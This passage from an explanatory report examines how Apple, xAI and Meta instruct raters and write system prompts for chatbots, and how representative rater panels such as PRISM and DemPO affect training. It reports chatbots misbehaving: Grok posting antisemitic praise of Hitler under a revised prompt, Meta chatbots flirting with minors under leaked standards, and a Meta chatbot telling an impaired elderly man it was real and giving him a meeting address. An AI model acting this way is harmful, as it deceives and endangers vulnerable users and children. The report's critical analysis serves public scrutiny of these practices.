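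Seventy updates a year is about one every five days, so the two versions Politico compared may differ by dozens of edits, most of which probably had nothing to do with the election. This supports Apple's account of routine maintenance. Frequent updates also mean that one rater in February and another in April could label the same answer differently while both followed their instructions. Nobody could distinguish such changes from real disagreement unless the dataset recorded the guideline version with each label.

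### A correction toward neutrality?

Some commentators thought the revision made the guidelines fairer. In *Regarding Apple's AI guidelines shift*, Wynne calls it a correction and argues that well-meant attempts to prevent harm can put particular political views into a chatbot's answers. The old definition of intolerance, which included "reluctance to embrace diversity", gives this argument some support. Some people oppose diversity programs because they think employers should ignore race. A rater who took the definition literally could have marked a fair summary of that view as harmful.

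AppleInsider considers the revision a routine update. When Apple marks a topic as controversial, raters should look for an answer with more consideration, context and evidence, rather than a refusal. The site also points out that Apple has kept its own diversity programs, which would be odd if the company were trying to appease the administration.

Deleting a contested definition does not make a guideline neutral. If Apple now forbids discrimination without saying much about what it is, the raters in Barcelona have to rely on their own opinions, as raters did in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. One rater may think that discrimination requires intent, while another may include a hiring rule that unintentionally puts a minority at a disadvantage, which is close to what people mean by systemic racism.

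Apple added vaccines to the sensitive topics. Whether a government should require vaccination is partly a question of values, so an answer that presents several views may be best. But vaccines don't cause autism, and raters who rewarded "balance" on that question too would teach a model to treat a settled fact as a matter of opinion. Asking for more evidence should have the opposite effect, and the January guideline counted false medical claims as harmful. The published extracts don't show which kind of answer Apple wants.

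The guidelines also protect Apple itself. AppleInsider reports that contractors have to flag content that might disparage the company's executives, a rule it considers neither controversial nor unusual. A company has obvious reasons for such a rule, but someone who asks an Apple assistant about a complaint against Apple has an interest in knowing that its raters had special instructions on the subject.

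### xAI's tutors and "woke ideology"

xAI calls its raters tutors. In February 2025 Business Insider reported on internal documents and interviews with people who had trained the company's chatbot, Grok. One training document told tutors to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" in answers, and described wokeness as a breeding ground for bias. A sample question asked whether it is possible to be racist against white people. Several workers felt that the training favored right-wing views, and one told the reporter that they seemed to be building "the MAGA version of ChatGPT".

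The answer to the sample question depends on what "racist" means. If racism is prejudice based on race, the answer is yes. Some scholars and activists reserve the word for prejudice backed by social power, and many of them would answer no for countries where white people hold most of that power. A good answer could explain both meanings. A tutor looking for woke ideology has a reason to penalize an answer that gives only the second meaning, but no similar reason to penalize one that gives only the first.

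Musk's stated aim is to counter bias. He envisions Grok as an alternative to chatbots he views as left-leaning, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports that he has also said "woke" ideas are hard to remove even from Grok because the internet contains so many of them. His concern has some basis, since many chatbots lean toward Democrats in some tests.

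One-sided instructions can make a model more balanced. Suppose tutors who are told to look for left-wing slant catch 80% of the answers that have it, but only 40% of answers with a right-wing slant. In a batch with 150 left-slanted and 50 right-slanted answers, they would miss 30 of each. In a batch with 100 of each, they would miss 20 left-slanted answers and 60 right-slanted ones. The same instruction would correct an imbalance in the first batch and create one in the second. A developer who wants neutrality therefore has to measure the model's slant first, and change the instruction once the slant is gone.

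xAI has published one such measurement. For xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company asked Grok pairs of mirrored questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and whether liberals are more violent than conservatives. An LLM judge then compared the two answers for differences in sentiment and scored each pair 0 for no bias, 0.5 for some or 1 for significant bias. The average was 0.36. That could mean that 36% of pairs showed significant bias and the rest none, or that 72% showed some bias. The average also doesn't show which side the answers favored, so it can't confirm that the tutors were correcting a slant to the left.

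xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) contains no measure of political bias. It does report a related test, in which users with opposite beliefs asked the same question and Grok's answers differed substantially in 35% of pairs, almost the same as for Grok 4. Both documents mention human feedback or human reward signals in training, but neither explains what the company told its tutors.

In September 2025 xAI dismissed at least 500 of its AI tutors. According to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*, the company cut off their system access the evening it told them and promised to pay them until the end of November. The Week (2025) reports that the team's chat channel shrank from more than 1,500 members to just over 1,000 within hours. xAI wrote that it no longer needed most of its generalists and would hire ten times as many specialists, in fields like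 finance, medicine and science. By June 2026 the team included hundreds of experts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

A physicist is better than a generalist at checking a derivation, but no comparable qualification makes someone a better judge of whether an answer is "woke". xAI has not said who rates political answers now or whether the instructions from February still apply. If Grok's politics changed after September, the cause could be the new tutors, new instructions or something else.

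### How to test a guideline's effect

Nobody outside Apple or xAI has measured what these documents did to a model. Observing Grok's behavior from outside doesn't isolate the tutors' effect. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations with six chatbots and randomly varied the political identity the user revealed. On abortion, Grok 3 adapted its position to both liberal and conservative users, while the newer Grok 4.3 adapted only to conservatives. The difference could come from tutors' ratings, automated rewards or instructions xAI added after training. Timoneda notes that developers disclose too little for outsiders to tell which step produced a chatbot's behavior.

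A direct test would apply both versions of a guideline to the same answers. Apple could randomly divide the 200 raters in Barcelona, give half of them the old guideline and half the new one, and have each person rate ten answers about diversity policies. That would produce 1,000 ratings per version. If raters call about 20% of the answers harmful, the standard error of the difference between the versions is

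√(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000) ≈ 1.8 percentage points,

or somewhat more because some raters are stricter than others. The test would probably detect a difference of six points, and it would take each person an hour or so. If the two groups also rated answers about recipes or travel, Apple could check whether one group was simply stricter about everything.

This would show an effect on the labels but not on the model, because training can remove differences between labels. To test the model, Apple would also have to train two copies of it, one on each set of ratings, and compare their answers, much as Ali and colleagues did with ratings from different groups.

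Apple may not use all of these ratings for training. It told Politico that outside vendors help evaluate its models. Even if the raters in Barcelona only test models, their judgments may still affect users by influencing which version Apple releases and which faults its engineers fix.

Outsiders could run the labeling test if they had both complete guidelines, but the press has published only extracts. Giving the two versions to an LLM judge would be cheaper than hiring raters, but it would measure how that model responds to the wording, and people may respond differently.

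### Grok's published prompt

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company gives a finished model along with each user's message. Unlike training labels, it requires no raters and doesn't change the model's parameters, so the company can add or remove a line in minutes, which makes its effect much easier to test. In May 2025, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts after what it called an "unauthorized modification" made the chatbot bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball.

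Over the weekend of July 4, 2025, xAI told Grok in its published prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. Because the prompt was public, outsiders could link the instruction to the posts almost immediately. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, guessed that the posts resulted from this instruction combined with another, to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased.

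xAI's own explanation was different. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said that an update on July 7 had accidentally restored some outdated instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. Its staff then ran experiments, including ablations, in which researchers remove parts of a system to find out what each part does. They blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the last told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together, these led Grok to echo extremist posts.

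Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out that the line about offending people never appears in the history of the published prompts. If xAI's account is correct, outsiders blamed a plausible published line because they couldn't see the lines that caused the incident. xAI kept a version of the published line. The revised prompt quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* still allowed politically incorrect claims but required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims".

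The prompt may not fully explain the incident either. Willison reports that Ian Bicking thought it credulous to blame the prompt alone. A model with different training might have responded to the same lines with crude jokes rather than praise for Hitler. The tutors' ratings could have made Grok more or less susceptible to such a prompt, but there is no way to tell from the public record.

New York Times reporters used the published prompts for a more systematic test. They asked Grok 41 political questions under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, as described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By July 11, the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, mostly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData (2025). The reporters could attribute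 these shifts to the prompts because they asked the same questions under each one. Nobody has been able to make this comparison for the guidelines at Apple or xAI.

The Times also tested a version of Grok for businesses that runs without the editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, like those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is some evidence that the tutors had not pushed the underlying model far to the right by the summer of 2025. But a test of 41 questions could easily miss a modest push, and the Times had no copy of Grok trained without the tutors' ratings for comparison. If the model would otherwise have leaned left, neutral answers might even mean that the tutors had succeeded in moving it to the right.

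Published prompts are also useful to researchers. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes a method for detecting ideological changes in a chatbot. To test it on a realistic case, the researchers wrote a second version of Grok 4's published prompt, slanted toward a conservative Christian worldview.

Two weeks after the incident, 16 members of Congress from both parties demanded an explanation from Musk. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), they asked whether xAI limits bias in its training data and what tests it runs before releasing an update, and requested written answers by August 11. They did not ask what xAI tells its tutors, although Business Insider had reported on those instructions five months earlier.

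As of September 2026, xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI on the code-sharing site GitHub, had not updated its public collection of prompts since November 18, 2025. It released Grok 4.20 in the meantime, so an outsider trying to explain that model's behavior may be reading instructions written for an older model.

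## Meta's leaked standards for chatbot content

Apple and xAI mostly faced bad publicity over their leaked instructions, but Meta also faced government scrutiny. Within a month of a leak in August 2025, a senator had demanded every draft of the company's chatbot guideline, 44 state attorneys general had warned the industry, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had ordered seven companies to explain how they test chatbots. Meta deleted the passages about children that had caused the most outrage, but initially left others in place. Its $17 billion settlement with the states in 2026 ended a lawsuit filed before the leak.

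### Where the document drew its lines

The Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz revealed the document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", on August 14, 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints his two articles, which contributed to a Pulitzer Prize. According to the document, which ran to more than 200 pages, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it. Staff and contractors used it to decide which answers were acceptable when they built and trained the Meta AI assistant and the chatbot characters on Meta's platforms.

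In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025), Horwitz described one entry that gave a sample prompt, an acceptable answer and the reason for accepting it. Other entries also showed an unacceptable answer. The table combines examples from Reuters and *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* (Jackson, 2025).

| Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
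|---|---|---|
| Romance with minors | "Romantic or sensual" conversation, and praise for a child's looks | Describing sexual acts in roleplay with a child, or describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable |
| Race and other protected traits | Statements that "demean" people, such as an argument that one race is less intelligent | Statements that "dehumanize" people, such as comparing them to animals |
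| False information | An invented story about a real person's health, with a disclaimer | – |
| Medical, legal and financial advice | A plainly false statement about treating cancer | Definitive advice in phrases such as "I recommend" |
| Violent images | Adults, including elderly people, being punched or kicked | Death or gore |

Meta offered its chatbots to users aged 13 and over, but its rule against describing a child as sexually desirable covered only children under 13, so it left out teenagers who were allowed to use them. The standards also approved an answer that admired the body of a user who claimed to be eight.

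One entry on health allowed a chatbot to claim that healing crystals are a typical treatment for advanced colon cancer, because there was "no policy requirement for information to be accurate". Read literally, the standards would have required a trainer to accept that claim but reject "I recommend that you see an oncologist".

### How trainers and testers use such a standard

The standards set a minimum for acceptable answers, which according to the document were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Horwitz told Hendrix that the standards showed where Meta would not intervene, even if the model's answer was a little unfortunate.

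A minimum standard can still affect what a model learns. Suppose a teenager tells a chatbot about feeling lonely, and the model produces one friendly answer and one flirtatious one. If trainers mark both as acceptable, their labels don't teach it to avoid flirting. Other training signals, such as preference labels or a reward for keeping users talking, then determine which answer it learns to give. Current and former employees told Reuters that the policies reflected Meta's emphasis on engagement. Two of them said that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment on that.

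Reuters did not report how Meta converted trainers' judgments into rewards, so it is unknown how much the standards influenced the chatbots' behavior. The Wall Street Journal had documented that behavior in April 2025, reporting that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual conversations with users, including children.

Such a standard can also affect red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful answers. A tester applying the standard would not have reported a chatbot for flirting with a supposed child. Measuring agreement between trainers would not have exposed the problem either.

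### Who demanded answers, and what they got

Questions from Reuters had the quickest result, although Reuters had no power to compel Meta to act. Before the articles appeared, Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and deleted the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. It refused to hand over the revised version.

On August 15 Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, opened an inquiry. His letter, *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025), gave Meta until September 19 to produce every draft and version of the standards, its "evaluator guidelines", and documents showing who had decided to change the rules, when and why. These requests went much further than those in a letter members of Congress had sent to xAI a few weeks earlier, which did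 not ask what the company told its tutors.

A chairman's letter does not have the force of a committee subpoena. According to BABL AI's *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns*, Meta turned over some materials and Zuckerberg declined to testify. After a hearing at which parents spoke about their children's suicides, Hawley extended his demands to Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap, his office announced on September 18 in *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025).

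Edward Markey, a Democratic senator, had even less leverage. On September 8, Markey (2025) asked Meta for the document, how staff added and approved its examples, and whether red teams used it. An outsider would need this information to trace a label back to a decision. He complained that Meta had ignored his 2023 request to keep minors away from its chatbots and had not told him whether it had studied the chatbots' effects on young users.

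On August 25, 44 state attorneys general, who can investigate and sue companies, wrote to Meta and other AI developers, including OpenAI, Google, Apple, xAI and Anthropic. They admitted that watchdogs had acted too slowly on social media, according to 404 Media, and promised to hold companies accountable if they knowingly harmed children. By the end of the month, BABL AI reports, Meta had announced stricter training rules for conversations with teenagers about self-harm, eating disorders and sex. So many people had criticized the company by then that the change can't be attributed to any single letter.

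The FTC had the strongest power to demand information. On September 10 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to report on their chatbots' effects on children. PPC Land reports that they had 45 days to answer. The companies had to explain how they generate answers, approve characters, test for harm and enforce their own rules. The FTC (2025) did not list instructions to raters as a separate topic, though a full answer on testing would be hard to give without them. The FTC can take companies to court, but it issued these orders under its power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, so the study itself could not end in a penalty.

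The public learned about Meta's new rules through another leak, when Business Insider obtained revised guidelines for contractors. According to Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*, the guidelines bar romantic roleplay if the user is a minor or asks the chatbot to play one, and they bar advice to minors about intimate contact. Chatbots may still discuss child abuse but must not encourage or enable it. The revision changes what contractors should label unacceptable. To apply the rules, though, Meta has to know which users are minors, and Hawley had asked what it does when it doesn't know a user's age.

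### The lawsuits of 2026

Courts imposed much larger costs on Meta in 2026, but these had little to do with the leak. In August, a New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $567 million on top of a jury's $375 million verdict. According to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*, the jury had found that Meta hid the full extent of the mental health harms its apps caused.

Later that month, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general of states, territories and the District of Columbia for up to $17.1 billion, about $12 billion of it guaranteed. The states' 2023 lawsuit accused Meta of designing addictive features and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) describes terms that include time limits, fewer notifications and an independent auditor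 with access to internal documents, but no rules for chatbots. Meta must also learn to distinguish children, teenagers and adults within a year, which may still matter for chatbots. The auditor's reports will apparently be confidential, so officials may see more than the public does.

The settlement is connected to an earlier leak. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that the investigation behind the lawsuit followed newspaper articles, beginning with The Wall Street Journal's in 2021. Horwitz also broke that story. The settlement came five years after the first articles, so late 2026 may be too early to judge what the chatbot standards will cost Meta.

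On October 14, 2026, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI. Many of their claims resemble those against Meta, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. These suits seem to be modeled on the social media litigation rather than on the leaked guideline. About two months after the Meta settlement, nearly all the attorneys general also asked Congress for stronger protection of minors online, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*.

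### Meta's explanation

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said the company prohibits content that sexualizes children and should never have allowed such conversations, but conceded that enforcement had been inconsistent. Horwitz understood Meta to mean that its senior policy staff had never meant to authorize these conversations.

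This could be partly true. People who sign off on 200 pages may not read every example, and one team can write a working document that contradicts another team's policy. But the document stated the permission as a general rule, gave reasons and set limits by age and type of content, so somebody had thought about what to allow. Meta had also used the guidelines internally, as Markey pointed out, and by its own account it removed the passages only after Reuters asked about them. Whatever senior staff intended, a contractor who followed the document would have labeled the answers acceptable, even if a stricter policy existed elsewhere in the company.

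### Why this leak had consequences

The Meta case differed from the leaks at Apple and xAI because the people at risk were children, the text explicitly permitted the chatbot behavior at issue, Meta confirmed the text was authentic, and officials already had laws to apply. The FTC enforces a children's privacy rule, and states have consumer protection laws. Quartz reports that the attorneys general also argued that using a machine does not excuse conduct that would be illegal for a human. They had no comparable law to cite against instructing raters to look for "woke ideology".

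The written permission mattered because someone had to decide to write and approve it, whereas a company can blame bad behavior alone on an unpredictable model. Officials already knew how the chatbots behaved, and 28 attorneys general had written to Meta about it in May. In the Tennessee Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025), Jonathan Skrmetti, who led the larger group in August, said that an algorithm that goes astray can be fixed, but that it is another matter when the people running a company adopt guidelines that authorize grooming.

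A comparison within the document suggests that clear wording was not enough to get a passage revised. The passage on race was as explicit as the one on children, concerned an identifiable group and came from the same authenticated document. Meta had no comment on it, and Stone said that the other passages Reuters had flagged had not been revised. The main differences were that American law gives officials much less control over demeaning speech about race, and that politicians who agree about protecting children disagree about how much offensive speech a company should suppress. Press attention also differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the law.

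The episode also gives companies a reason to write less down, since a vaguer guideline would have embarrassed Meta less and given outsiders no specific rule to object to. Willison (2025), in *15th August 2025*, however, wants AI developers to be more open about such decisions, and calls documents like this some of the best available descriptions of how chatbots can be expected to behave.

### The passages that got less attention

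Critics can fairly object that officials acted on the most shocking lines and neglected the rest. The other Reuters article was about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairments after a stroke, who exchanged messages with a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie". It told him it was real, flirted with him and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he fell while hurrying to catch a train there, and he died three days later. Reuters found no rule in the standards against a chatbot claiming to be a person or proposing a meeting. When Meta deleted the passages about children, it kept those that allowed false information and romantic roleplay with adults.

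Robert Mahari, a Stanford researcher quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), worried that policymakers would focus on age limits and neglect vulnerable adults. Most official action since then fits his prediction. A few officials asked broader questions. Hawley wanted records on medical advice, and Senator Schatz's office (2025) asked in a letter of August 19 whether Meta's revisions covered violent and false content, though this letter too focused on what children would see.

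Some of the neglected rules are also harder to judge than the ones about children. A novelist needs false stories, and a teacher might want a racist argument written out so that students can critique it. But Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor quoted in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, was puzzled that Meta would allow the passage on race, and distinguished between a company letting a user post such material and producing it itself. The Reuters commentary *Facebook teaches early lesson in unbounded AI risk* (2025) argued that any attempt to limit chatbots' answers will either fall short or draw developers into divisive social issues.

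These difficulties don't arise when a chatbot tells a confused man it is human. New York and Maine had already passed laws requiring disclosure that a chatbot is not a real person. New York's law requires a reminder at least every three hours. Legislators elsewhere could have adopted the same rule without taking a position on race, satire or romance.

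## Rater panels chosen to represent a population

OpenAI, Apple, xAI and Meta decided themselves who would judge their chatbots' answers. Some researchers want developers to use a representative panel instead, selecting or weighting raters to match a population on chosen traits such as age and education. In a 2026 experiment, a model trained on one such panel's preferences did better than one trained on the preferences of a much larger, unbalanced pool, but the experiment can't show that the match with the population was the reason.

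### Quotas, weights and lotteries

People who sign up for paid rating work differ from the general public. A quota corrects this by setting how many raters of each kind a panel needs. If half of a population are women, a panel of 145 with a 10% tolerance needs between 66 and 79 women. Quotas usually cover one trait at a time, so a panel can have the right share of graduates and the right share of people over 40 but no graduates over 40.

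Weighting keeps every rater but counts some more than others. Suppose a pool of 1,000 raters is 70% under 40, while the population is 45% under 40. Each younger rater gets a weight of 0.45 / 0.70 = 0.64, and each older one gets 0.55 / 0.30 = 1.83. If 60% of the younger raters and 30% of the older ones call a post toxic, the unweighted share is 51% and the weighted share is 43.5%, so weighting changes the majority label from toxic to not toxic.

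The correction costs precision, because more now depends on the 300 older raters. The usual estimate of the effective number of raters is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

1,000² / (700 × 0.64² + 300 × 1.83²) ≈ 770.

The weighted pool carries about as much information as 770 equally weighted raters. Weighting also assumes that older people who rate chatbots online think like older people who don't, and it can't represent a group that has no raters in the pool.

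Sortition, which organizers of citizens' assemblies use to choose members, is a lottery among all the panels that meet the quotas. Suppose a panel needs two graduates and two people without a degree, and the pool contains eight graduates but only two people without a degree. Those two have to serve every time. An organizer could fill the other seats with the same two graduates every time and still meet the quotas. An algorithm called LEXIMIN sets the lottery's probabilities so that the smallest chance of selection is as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. In this example, it gives each graduate a one in four chance.

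### PRISM

Sortition requires a record of each rater's traits, which few preference datasets include. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is one that does. The researchers recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific. Participants first described themselves, their values and how they thought a chatbot should behave. The researchers then asked each participant to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about a subject that divides their community.

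Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100, then continued the conversation with their favorite model. The researchers gave no guideline on what makes an answer good, so the scores are descriptive labels.

The British and American samples roughly match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, the researchers balanced only gender, where they could. White, Western and educated people are still overrepresented, and everyone spoke English.

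Kirk and colleagues used the ratings to simulate letting a small group choose one chatbot for everybody. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the population rated poorly, and groups of men tended to pick models that suited other people less well. Models picked by groups of 100 white Americans had slightly higher average ratings among all Americans than models picked by representative groups of the same size, but the average hid a worse result for non-white Americans. Even a representative group could not have picked a model that most people preferred, because the most popular one was the favorite only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others.

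### Training on a panel drawn by lottery

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) applied sortition to the 1,394 PRISM raters with usable preferences. They call their method DemPO. They set quotas from American population figures for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet every quota had 145 members.

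The "hard panel" scheme draws one panel and trains only on its members' preferences. The "soft panel" scheme keeps everyone but weights each rater by the chance of being drawn. Let L_i be the average training loss on rater i's comparisons, which is low when the model favors the answers that rater preferred, and let π_i be that rater's chance of selection. The hard scheme minimizes the average of L_i over the 145 members. The soft scheme minimizes

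(1/145) × Σ π_i L_i

over all the raters. Because rater i is on the panel with probability π_i, this is exactly what the hard scheme minimizes on average over many draws of the lottery.

The researchers trained Llama models of three sizes with DPO. They judged the models against a "constitution" of 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped write in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions about each principle and ranked the models' answers to all 3,000 questions five times, producing 15,000 rankings. The table shows the results for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

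| Training data | Raters | Preference pairs | Rivals beaten, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's American sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394, weighted | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Everyone | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| None | – | – | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, the hard panel's model beat the model trained on everyone 61.8% of the time and the one trained on the American sample 57.6% of the time. The soft panel's model beat the model trained on everyone only 52.0% of the time.

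Sana and colleagues combined the rankings with six methods: Borda, Copeland, Kemeny-Young, Bradley-Terry, Plackett-Luce and Mallows. Some count how many rivals a model beats, some find the order that conflicts least with the individual rankings, and others estimate a strength score for each model. The hard panel came first under all six. All six use the same 15,000 rankings, so their agreement shows only that the result doesn't depend on which of these methods is used.

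### What else could explain the hard panel's lead

Both panels are designed to match the population on average, but the hard panel's gain over training on everyone was about seven times the soft panel's. If matching the population produced the gain, the soft panel's should have been much larger.

The hard panel may have done well because of which raters happened to be drawn. The researchers drew only one such panel, and Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of PRISM's best models changed considerably depending on which 100 people they sampled. The published confidence interval for the hard panel's win rate, 60.2% to 63.4%, doesn't account for this variation because it comes from resampling the judge's rankings rather than the raters.

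The amount of repetition also differed. Every model received the same number of training updates, so the hard panel's model went through its small dataset about 20 times, while the models trained on everyone went through theirs twice. The model trained on the American sample, the second smallest dataset, came second. Sana and colleagues retrained the hard panel's model with fewer updates, so that its parameters changed about as much as those of the model trained on everyone. It still came first, but it also still went through its data about 12 times. A direct check would be to train on several random groups of 145 raters without quotas and on several panels drawn by lottery.

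Even the soft panel's small lead may have little to do with demographics. Unlike ordinary training on everyone, the soft scheme also prevents raters who supplied many comparisons from counting more than others.

The researchers report that the panels' advantage grew with model size. The soft panel's lead over training on everyone did grow, from 0.04 rivals beaten with the smallest model to 0.08 with the largest, but the hard panel's lead rose from 0.49 to 0.56 and then fell to 0.53.

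The panel beat the all-American sample even though only 56 of its 145 members came from PRISM's American study, so having American raters can't by itself explain the result. The measure still appears to favor the method, because Americans wrote the principles and the quotas describe Americans.

A bigger problem is that the principles include only statements that won broad agreement, such as that answers should be friendly and easy to understand. Raters of almost any background like clear answers, so the test may largely have measured general quality. A representative panel should differ most from an unbalanced one on divisive questions, and the project that produced the principles had filtered those out. Another problem is that GPT-5.2 both wrote the questions and judged the answers. New raters chosen to represent Americans could instead compare the models' answers to contested questions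 without knowing which model wrote each one.

### When no answer offers what a rater wants

Even a panel that perfectly represents a population can choose only among the answers it sees. Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most of them at Meta, give the example in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) of someone who tells a chatbot about struggling with a loss. One user would like an answer that draws on faith, and another would like a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, a religious rater can only pick the secular answer they find least disappointing, and the label won't record that they wanted a religious one.

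To find out how often this happens, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited samples that matched each country on age, gender, education and region, and also on race in the United States. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each. For most requests, two answers leaned toward opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was a model's default. Most requests concerned the two dimensions from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular values, and survival versus self-expression values.

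People varied widely within each country but only slightly between countries. When the 21 models answered the same requests in English, they almost always leaned toward secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models.

Some of the variation among people is probably noise, because each person's score on a dimension is based on about seven choices. People who ignored the values and picked among the three scored answers by style would score 0.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. Most people's scores were near the middle. The models' scores vary less partly because each is an average over every request.

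The answers offered to raters provide firmer evidence. When a model wrote sets of four independent answers, only 15% of the sets included an answer expressing traditional values, and 30% included one expressing survival values. Making the model's word choices more random did not reliably help. The exact percentages are uncertain because an LLM judge classified the answers, and it agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% to 91% of the time.

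To remedy this, the researchers asked one model to write all four answers together and make them "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer to 53%.

They then tested whether this helps a model learn. They used GPT-4o to simulate a rater who always prefers the more traditional answer, and trained a small Llama model on its choices with DPO. When the candidates were PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, the trained model's answer was more traditional than the untrained model's 56% of the time, where 50% means no change. With the new candidates, the figure was 81%. GPT-4o both chose the training labels and scored the results, so the test shows what a model can learn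 from such labels, but not whether religious users would like its answers.

This also limits what DemPO could achieve, since its panel chose among PRISM's original answers. Improving the candidate answers may sometimes matter more than improving the panel. Someone still has to decide what counts as diverse, and here the researchers left that to the model, which included no traditional answer in 40% of cases.

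### The difficulty of recruiting a balanced pool

Zhang and colleagues used their method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the same five countries. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so users of the dataset can see how raters' preferences differ on the same prompt.

The researchers tried to match the raters to each country's generative AI users by age, gender, ethnicity and education, but largely failed at first. In India, 69% of the raters were men. Raters over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. All raters had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and auditors had to read the raters' explanations. This requirement probably made it harder to recruit people with less schooling outside the United States.

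After a second round of recruitment, the researchers used a sortition algorithm to pick a balanced subset from each country. They had to drop education as a criterion, and about three quarters of the 350 Americans in the subset had finished a course of study after secondary school. Balancing age, gender and ethnicity made the political mix slightly more lopsided, with about 34% of the American subset leaning left and 15% leaning right, compared with 33% and 17% of all the American raters. The researchers warn users not to treat these subsets as fully representative.

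### Panels that write the rules

A panel can also propose the principles that raters or an LLM judge will apply. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Collective Constitutional AI*, at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group. DemPO later used the principles their participants supplied as its evaluation standard.

The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population on age, gender, income and region. They could not balance race because the survey company didn't track it for them. They also screened out people who had never read or talked about generative AI. Participants voted on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and could add their own after voting on 30. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive material and requests they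 considered unworkable, such as having the AI report crimes, leaving 275 statements.

Software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, so that a majority could not outvote everyone else. A statement's score was the probability that a random member of one group agreed with it, multiplied by the same probability for the other group. Suppose the groups contain two thirds and one third of the participants, and 88% of all participants support each of two statements. The first statement has 88% support in both groups, so its score is 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.77. The second has the support of everyone in the larger group but only 64% of the smaller one, so its score is 1 × 0.64 = 0.64. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the first statement would be included.

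About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in the one Anthropic was using. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on being accessible to people with disabilities, and it more often described good behavior than prohibited bad behavior.

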